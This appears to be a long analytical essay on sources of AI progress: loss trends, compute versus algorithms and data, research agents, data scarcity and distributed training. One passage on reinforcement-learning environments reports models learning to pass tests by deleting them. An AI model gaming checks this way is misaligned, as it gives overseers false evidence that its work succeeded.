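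A lasting increase in the rate of progress is still valuable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that these gains had run out by late 2026.

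In Recht's terms, developers got diminishing returns from pretraining and moved their money to stages where returns were still high. The 2020 scaling laws could not have predicted this shift because they describe only one kind of training.

### The loss record of 2026

Pretraining loss then began to fall quickly again. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the techniques behind modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards. The "log-perplexity" in his post is the loss defined in the first section.

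In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All the models were tested on the same sample of code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how METR fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

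overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures, which are easier to grasp as probabilities:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Standard scaling laws lead one to expect the opposite of an acceleration. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the power law at the start of this section gives

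fall in one year = (L − L∞) × (1 − g^(−α))

As the loss L approaches its limit L∞, it falls by less each year. For loss to fall seven times as fast, compute must suddenly have grown much faster, or OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a less dramatic explanation, that the steep line reflects a backlog of improvements being applied at once. gw notes that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years. Brockman described a model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements together, on computers it had been buying all along.

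The size of the total fall supports gw. At the exponent of 2020, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 takes

(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^20 ≈ 37

times the compute. Over the three and a half years or so between the two models, compute that grew fivefold a year would have multiplied about 280 times. OpenAI's progress over the whole period was therefore slower than the old formula predicts for a company that kept to the industry's pace. The exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, so this is a rough check. But it shows that an ordinary scaling law could produce the endpoint of the record even though it couldn't produce the bend. GPT-4.5 also points this way, since it had reached the level of a 2026 model a year before the bend.

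Some of the bend might be measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise a model's loss per token even if the model is no worse, and might make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. Because the test consists of code, a company can also lower the loss by adding more code to the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the choice of how much code to include among the unglamorous sources of recent gains.

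These doubts don't explain the whole fall. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in a post by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 experiments and is now the company's chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two curves use different test data, so nobody can compare their levels.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The two histories confirm this. From 2024, OpenAI's capability scores climbed while its loss barely changed. In 2026 its loss dropped, but according to METR, two broad capability indexes showed no corresponding change of pace. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a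 longer answer, a skill that raises test scores with little effect on loss.

The most useful chart for the 2019 argument would plot the losses in OpenAI's record against training compute. OpenAI has published them only against date. Raschka would like to see the compute chart, which would show whether the 2026 models lie on the old curve or below it. If they lie on it, more compute explains the fall in loss. If they lie below it, better methods and data also contributed, as they did in small tests in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

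Results from the next year or so should also help distinguish the two explanations. If gw is right that the line is steep because of a one-time backlog, it should flatten again, whereas a real change in the speed of research would keep it steep. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Based on the 2020 scaling exponent, reaching that range from a loss of 0.76 takes 5 to 9 times the compute, which is little more than a year's growth at the recent rate.

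## How much of the progress came from compute

Many of OpenAI's critics agreed that compute helps but thought ideas or data were scarcer. Developers have had more compute, better algorithms and better data almost every year since 2012, so the models' improvement doesn't settle the dispute. Researchers therefore compare the compute needed to reach the same performance in different years. If the amount falls, better methods or data have replaced some of the compute.

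### Why the shares are hard to separate

Suppose a model's score is S = k × ln(C × A), where C is its training compute and A is the efficiency of its algorithms and data. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, then

yearly rise in S = k × (ln g + ln h)

Outsiders can measure the rise in scores and estimate g, but they know neither k nor h. Suppose scores rise 10 points a year while compute grows fivefold. If k is 5, compute accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and efficiency grows 1.5-fold. If k is 3, compute accounts for slightly less than half, and efficiency grows 5.6-fold. Both values of k fit the record exactly, because compute and efficiency rise together.

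To choose between them, researchers need cases where one input changed and the other didn't. They can retrain old and new designs under the same conditions, or find a family of models that differ only in scale. Retraining is affordable only for small models, and few developers publish such families.

### Image recognition, translation and games

In May 2020, ten months after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI published *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of image-recognition networks until each one matched AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed 4 passes through the training pictures instead of 90 and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the seven years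 between the two networks, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

They also collected figures for other tasks:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 times | 3 years |
| Translation | Google's GNMT | Transformer | 9 times | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 times | 1 year |
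| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Rerun | 5 times | 2 months |

The figures for Go and Dota each come from one group improving its own system over a short time, so Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing those rates with the others. The main result also depends on measurement choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

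Hernandez and Brown multiplied the efficiency gain up to 2018, about 25 times, by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest runs. The product is a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the share due to better algorithms is

ln 25 ÷ ln 7,500,000 ≈ 20%

They thought this estimate was too low, because nobody can measure how much less compute a task needs until some system has done it once. They guessed that a scaled-up version of DQN, the program that played Atari games, could have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. Counting inventions that make a task possible at all might multiply the contribution from algorithms by another 100, which would raise the algorithms' share to 38%. Compute would still account for most of the growth in the years on which OpenAI based its argument.

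### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In the largest study of language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected and statistically analysed results for 231 models on standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and added terms that make each parameter and each token of training text count for more every year. Their best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

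At that pace, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. By this estimate, compute supplied slightly less than two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in the models' predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among causes that work together. The method averages what each cause contributes over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose more compute halves a model's reducible loss of 1, and better algorithms cut it by a fifth. If compute comes first, it removes 0.5 and the algorithms then remove 0.1. If the algorithms come first, they remove 0.2 and compute then removes 0.4. The averages are 0.45 for compute and 0.15 for algorithms, so compute gets 75% of the credit.

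Applied to pairs of real models, the method gives these shares:

| Earlier model | Later model | Larger networks and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The last row covers the period in which OpenAI made its case to Microsoft, and it strongly supports that case. Algorithms' share of the progress shrank because spending on compute rose sharply. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

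The estimates have major limitations, however. The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that size. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reasoning methods of 2024 and later. It also counts gains from better training text as algorithmic progress, because the statistical method can't separate the two effects. Developers usually introduced new methods and larger compute budgets together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this would cut the estimated algorithmic progress about tenfold.

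### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Ho and colleagues assume in their main model that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this at MIT by training small networks with and without the main improvements of the period. They measured each improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one gets the same result with C ÷ f(C).

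Most of the improvements were small, and nearly every change to a network's components had a gain of less than 2. The improvements also overlapped, so a network with all of them had a gain of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test still left the total below 100 at this scale, far from 22,000.

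The Transformer accounts for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older type of network with a built-in memory. To reach a fairly high loss, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times less, and at the budgets of 2017 the advantage was about 77 times. From their figures, the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extended to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains are

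352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Both of the large factors grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Such a gain can't sensibly be credited to ideas or compute alone, because the Transformer would have been a modest improvement without the growth in compute, and the extra compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer. A laboratory that never went beyond 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from a decade of new algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

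The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against Transformers there is no progress after the first year.

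Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the data. Researchers have also spent much more time tuning Transformers than LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than the factor of 352.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks scale distorts companies' own measurements much less. He gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ for the same result, a 3.3-fold gain. If it tests the new methods at its 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Scale inflates the result only modestly because the company compares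 models a year apart, and Davidson suspects that companies compare even more often than that. His argument is sound for measurements over months, but it doesn't apply to the 22,000-fold figure, which covers nine years.

The most useful finding for OpenAI's argument is that a good idea can look unimpressive in a small test. A method might even do worse than others in small runs and better only in large ones. If so, researchers need big computers to find out which ideas are good, as Sutskever told Musk in 2017.

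### Estimates from test scores

Loss is a poor guide to recent progress, since reinforcement learning can improve a model without lowering it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on its general capability minus the test's difficulty:

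score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same method and data, so differences in capability came from compute. The average k was 0.168. With compute held constant, the capability of leading models rose by 0.297 a year, and therefore the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

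e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If compute grew fivefold a year, this implies that compute accounted for slightly under half of the progress. But the three generations gave very different values of k, and yearly efficiency gains could plausibly be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50. Compute's share could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 100%. Four models in each of three families, all from one company, are too few to narrow this range.

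Developers have better data, and Anthropic disclosed some of its own in December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 quotes Sam McCandlish making the same point in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Their main evidence is that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter in backslashN's discussion guessed that several of the Opus models were below that threshold and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models were above it. If that is right, Anthropic still used the most compute for its best models.

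Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is stronger evidence. On Anthropic's internal capability scale, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite its much larger pretraining run, while the reasoning model o1 scored 142.5 with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. A new training method, reinforcement learning, therefore raised the score more than the larger run did. Its early versions also took compute, but far less than GPT-4.5's pretraining.

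Kaplan's claim deserves weight because he can see budgets and results that outsiders can't. But Anthropic has not published the compute behind each model, so nobody else can calculate compute's share of the progress. He was also arguing that pretraining loss is an incomplete basis for limiting AI development, which is easier to defend if progress comes from other sources. Still, his account agrees with the middle of the Rosetta Stone range, and it reverses the balance of the GPT-2 years, when compute accounted for nearly all the progress.

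### Compute for finding better methods

In the same article, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about algorithms, because the studies above count only the compute used in a model's final training run, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge about their own figures. For example, much of EfficientNet's efficiency came from an automated search through many designs, but the 44-fold reduction in training compute doesn't account for the compute used in that search.

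The omission can be large. A developer who tests 300 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of the final run, uses three times as much compute on the tests as on the run. If one of those ideas then halves the compute needed for training, every study described so far will record a gain from algorithms, even though the developer could not have found the idea with fewer computers.

How far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a company buys research labour at a wage w and compute at a price r, and uses H of the first and K of the second. If it always buys the cheapest combination for a given amount of research, the elasticity is

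σ = (% change in K ÷ H) ÷ (% change in w ÷ r)

When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ% more compute per researcher. A standard formula for the amount of research, R, builds this in:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ says how much compute matters. If γ is one half and compute stays fixed at 1, extra labour has these effects on R:

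| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

When the elasticity σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1−γ). With an elasticity of 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many researchers join, because they are waiting for experiments to finish. With an elasticity of 2, researchers make up for the shortage of compute by choosing and designing their experiments better.

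In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using much more compute per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

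They then changed one assumption. Researchers may learn little about a large network from an experiment on a small one, so they might need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as the price of a computing operation fell. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

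The weakest part of the study is its data on research compute. The Information had reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a large training run, so applying a fixed ratio assumes that this number is constant. They admit this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data, but it ignores the growth in the size of useful experiments, which Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest is real. An elasticity between the two estimates is plausible, but the study's data are not enough to locate it more precisely.

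Whether the next dollar should go to compute depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If it is exactly 1, a company that spends efficiently gives each input a fixed share of its research budget. If it is below 1, an input's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and more of the budget goes to the input that is still scarce. Until recently compute was the input getting cheaper, but AI agents may now make research labour cheaper.

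### Agents that do AI research

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

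The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, as much as many companies would pay to employ another researcher. OpenAI's own cost is probably much lower. It is in effect buying research labour in the form of compute, which it could not do in 2019.

A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that research goes almost twice as fast. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by at most

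1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times

The true effect is probably smaller, since researchers give agents the tasks that suit agents, and someone has to check the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly describes AI research as a set of complementary tasks, so the work only people can do slows the rest. The paper leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could slow research further.

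Karthik Tadepalli puts that compute back in. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula with an elasticity of 1:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If agents quadruple the labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times. If compute quadruples too, progress speeds up fourfold. METR had estimated that AI accounted for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy proportionally more compute for their experiments. Counting this added compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

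The argument depends on how much extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers, and outsiders have had to guess that amount. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs and how a company divides its compute. Several years of such figures from a few companies would be enough to replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio with measured data.

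Agents don't explain the start of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss very well. Cotra and Denain date the change of pace to February 2026, when agents were probably completing less than a quarter of the tasks in OpenAI's comparison. Agents may have contributed more since then.

If agents keep improving, it will become harder to separate ideas from compute, because the same chip can run an agent that thinks of an experiment or run the experiment itself. Even if ideas are the bottleneck, a company could then sensibly respond by buying computers. But if ideas are a poor substitute for experiments (a low elasticity of substitution), the company would soon have more ideas than it could test and would need to use most of its chips for experiments.

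### Better data and more data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Patel and Han took one published training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained networks with different combinations of the two, and tested the results mostly with multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

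Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, and a test that small would understate methods whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better text gave at most a threefold gain, though they ran no experiments on it and called the figure highly uncertain. Even if Patel and Han's ratio is too high, their result is a good reason to doubt any account that credits progress only to compute and clever network designs.

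Training depends on the amount of text as well as its quality. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using the rest more than once. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

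That limit could be close. The 120 trillion tokens that Hoffmann's formula recommends for a run of Grok 4's size are already 40% of the central estimate. The ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow 2.2-fold. The time until a run needs 300 trillion tokens is

ln(300 ÷ 120) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 1.2 years

It is 2.7 years at the upper estimate of the text stock. A developer who followed the 2022 recipe would therefore run short of text well before running out of money for chips. The critics who named data as the bottleneck had a strong case, and OpenAI did not answer it in its 2019 argument.

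Developers have several ways to delay the data shortage. They can repeat text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the same data are almost as good as new data, after which the benefit fades. Developers can also use private data, train on pictures and video, or have models write new text, known as synthetic data. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, including mathematics and code written by earlier Qwen models.

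Synthetic data lets a developer turn compute into data. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as predicting one. If a model of the same size generates the text and the developer keeps all of it, generation adds a third to the compute needed for training. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

Filtering makes synthetic text useful. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models get worse, losing rare facts and unusual phrasing first. Other researchers found that the damage is limited if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. Computers can check proofs and software much more reliably than history or legal advice, so extra compute relieves a shortage of data more easily in mathematics and programming.

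Reinforcement learning has created a need for another kind of data, training environments. An environment consists of a task, a simulated setting where the model can act, and a program that grades the result. For software, it might be a copy of a real project with a known bug and tests that pass once the model has fixed it. Each environment takes work to build, and a model that has mastered it learns little more from it. Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网.

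Agents can help build environments, which is another way to turn compute into data, but mistakes in those environments are harmful. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents in which its models did things nobody intended. For example, if a model can pass a test by deleting it, the model may learn to delete tests, and using more compute on that environment only gives it more practice at doing so.

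## Whether one organisation and one computing platform are needed

A scaling law gives the same prediction whether one company owns all the chips or a hundred companies own a few each. Brockman's claim that AGI needed a "unified" effort therefore depends on other evidence, about how engineers run very large computations and which organisations have made progress.

### Why a training run needs a fast network

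Engineers divide a training run between machines in two ways, which Microsoft explained when it announced its first supercomputer for OpenAI. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the network and works through its own share of the examples. In model parallelism, engineers put different layers of the network on different machines, because the whole network won't fit on one.

Data parallelism normally requires the copies of the model to stay identical. For each batch of examples, every machine calculates its own corrections to the parameters. The machines average these corrections, and each applies the average to its copy before starting the next batch, so every machine has to wait for the slowest one. Berner and colleagues describe training OpenAI Five this way.

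The time this takes depends on the size of the network and the speed of the connection. If each of N parameters needs a 32-bit correction and the connection carries B bits a second, sending one set of corrections takes

32 × N ÷ B seconds

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Each group of eight GPUs took about 40 seconds to calculate its share of an update.

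| Connection | Time to send one set of corrections |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second, as in Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer | 6 seconds |
| 500 megabits a second, a fast office line | 77 minutes |
| 110 megabits a second | 5.8 hours |

These are low estimates, because the usual averaging methods send about twice as much data. On the fastest connection, the exchange takes much less time than the calculation, and a good program can do most of it while the calculation runs. On the slowest connection, the GPUs would calculate for 40 seconds and then sit idle for almost six hours. The model needed more than 100,000 updates, so training it over that connection would have taken more than 65 years.

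Larger batches would make the exchanges less frequent, but beyond the critical batch size most of the extra calculation is wasted. Model parallelism makes a fast network even more important, because a machine can't start on its layers until the previous machine has sent its results.

### The Azure supercomputer

In May 2020, ten months after its investment, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The machine had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers, but never submitted the benchmark result that would have confirmed this, according to the reference page *Microsoft supercomputers*.

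OpenAI used the machine to train GPT-3. If each GPU did 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, which is a guess, all of them together did 300 petaflop/s and could have finished GPT-3's training run in

3,640 ÷ 300 ≈ 12 days

That is close to the seven to ten days that Sutskever had wanted in 2017 for the important experiments.

A standard cloud service would have been a poor substitute. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that each supercomputer Microsoft builds for training has one fast network connecting the whole machine. According to *Microsoft supercomputers*, ordinary Azure clusters probably connect only 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs this way, because connecting more requires an extra layer of switches that is useful only for training.

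Microsoft delivered a larger machine for GPT-4 in 2022 and was deploying a still larger one in 2024. In October 2026 an eBay seller offered 19,200 GPUs that apparently came from a Microsoft supercomputer, possibly one from 2022 or 2023. The platform Brockman described has in practice been a series of machines, each at the leading edge for only a few years.

### One training system for a game and a robot

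Software can outlast the computers it runs on. A good example is Rapid, OpenAI's system for reinforcement learning on many machines, which by 2019 had trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand.

For Dota 2, Rapid used four kinds of machine. Ordinary processors ran copies of the game, and a pool of GPUs chose the players' actions. A second pool of GPUs calculated corrections to the network and averaged them. A central store kept the newest parameters, which the other machines fetched about once a minute. The published total of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the second pool of GPUs, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The first pool and the ordinary processors each accounted for about another 30%, and everything else for 10%.

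To train the hand, OpenAI replaced the game with a physics simulation and kept the same learning algorithm. Akkaya and colleagues used 32 GPUs and 400 other machines to teach the hand to turn a block, and about twice as many of each for the Rubik's Cube. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's researchers had already credited the hand's skill partly to large-scale training infrastructure, and also to varied simulations, a network with memory, and sensors they could model in the simulator.

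Rapid shows one advantage of doing different projects in the same organisation. The robotics team could train at large scale without first building a system like it. The Dota paper has 25 authors and the Rubik's Cube paper has 18, but only one person, Jonas Schneider, is on both lists. Sharing Rapid saved only part of the work, because each team still had to write its own simulator interface and rewards.

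OpenAI Five ran on cloud computers from Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so the platform that mattered for the project was OpenAI's own software.

### Where research and engineering overlap

Early in the Dota project, the machines running the game sent in their data only after a whole game had finished, when the data could be several hours old and the network had changed thousands of times. Berner and colleagues found that corrections based on such old data were often useless or harmful. A researcher who saw only that the program had stopped learning might have blamed the algorithm. They solved the problem by having the machines send data after about every 30 seconds of play.

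The team also needed special tools to carry over the trained network whenever its design or the game changed. Training a new network from scratch took about two months. Doing that after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, but the whole project took ten. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would probably have made fewer changes without the tools.

Their list of contributors reflects this mixture of work. Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor set the research direction and developed the first version of Rapid. The list credits a single group with training the final system, extending the tools for large-scale learning and testing the system against human players.

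Marin, an open project that publishes its code, data and experiments as it goes, is a more recent example. Its leaders expected a new design to make training 6.7 times as fast as their old recipe, but Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the gain was only 3.6 times on the Google chips they used. The team lost almost half of the expected speedup when it ran the design on real hardware. A research team that can't rewrite its own software, or ask an engineer to, has little chance of recovering such a loss.

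Hardware failures become a research problem too once a run is big enough. If a chip runs for an average time T before something interrupts it, a cluster of n chips will run without interruption for only

T ÷ n

If T is one year, 10,000 chips would have an interruption every 53 minutes, and 100,000 chips would have one every five minutes. When every chip in a run waits for all the others, each interruption can stop the whole run. Engineers can save the parameters often and restart quickly. Whether the chips need to wait at all depends on how the network learns.

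OpenAI has since reorganised around this kind of work. When Brockman returned from leave in November 2024, he started a group called Scaling, which combined the deep-learning engineers from the company's research and product teams. The group works on training new models and running ChatGPT, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. Brockman described AGI to Goldman as an engineering problem that runs from the design of models to chips and data centres, and said "the thing that's hard is execution".

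These cases strongly support his 2019 claim that research and software engineering belong together. They provide less evidence about how big the organisation has to be, since Marin's ten full-time staff do both.

### Training on computers far apart

Researchers have found ways to train with much slower connections. In 2023 a group at DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the network for many updates without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters and use the result to update a shared network, from which every site starts the next round. If they exchange results once every 100 updates, they need a hundredth of the usual traffic.

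The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on computers around the world. Lidin and colleagues then trained a model seven times as large. They exchanged results every 30 updates and compressed them heavily. From each block of 4,096 changes, a computer sent only the largest 64, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. It saved the rest to add to the next round. The number of bits sent per parameter was

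64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22

which is 146 times less than the usual 32.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Calculation between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time for each exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent calculating | 82% | 94.5% |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 32.7% | 67.1% |

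The 70 seconds may depend on faster connections than Lidin and colleagues state. Uploading about 2 gigabytes of compressed results at their figure of 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes. The model's quality is easier to check. On the same exam questions, a Meta model of similar size from 2023, trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The comparison is rough because the two models' training data differed, but training over the internet clearly did not ruin the result.

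In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest training run so far on computers spread around the world. A language model's training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about one and a half times GPT-3's compute and roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's. At most 20 groups of computers, usually with eight GPUs each, contributed to any one update. Nobody has shown that the method works with tens of thousands of GPUs.

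Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, and at least 70 participants did. A program checked whether each contribution lowered the loss, and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others. Although the hardware had many owners, one research organisation chose the design, the data and the training schedule. It extended the schedule when fewer computers joined than expected, and made the updates smaller when the loss stopped falling.

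Google has a different reason to loosen the connections between chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), its researchers divide a cluster into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects results from whichever groups are ready, as long as there are enough of them, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. When a chip fails, only its own group has to stop. The researchers simulated failures, assuming one interruption per chip each year, and calculated how much of the cluster's time would go to useful work:

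| Training method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at every failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

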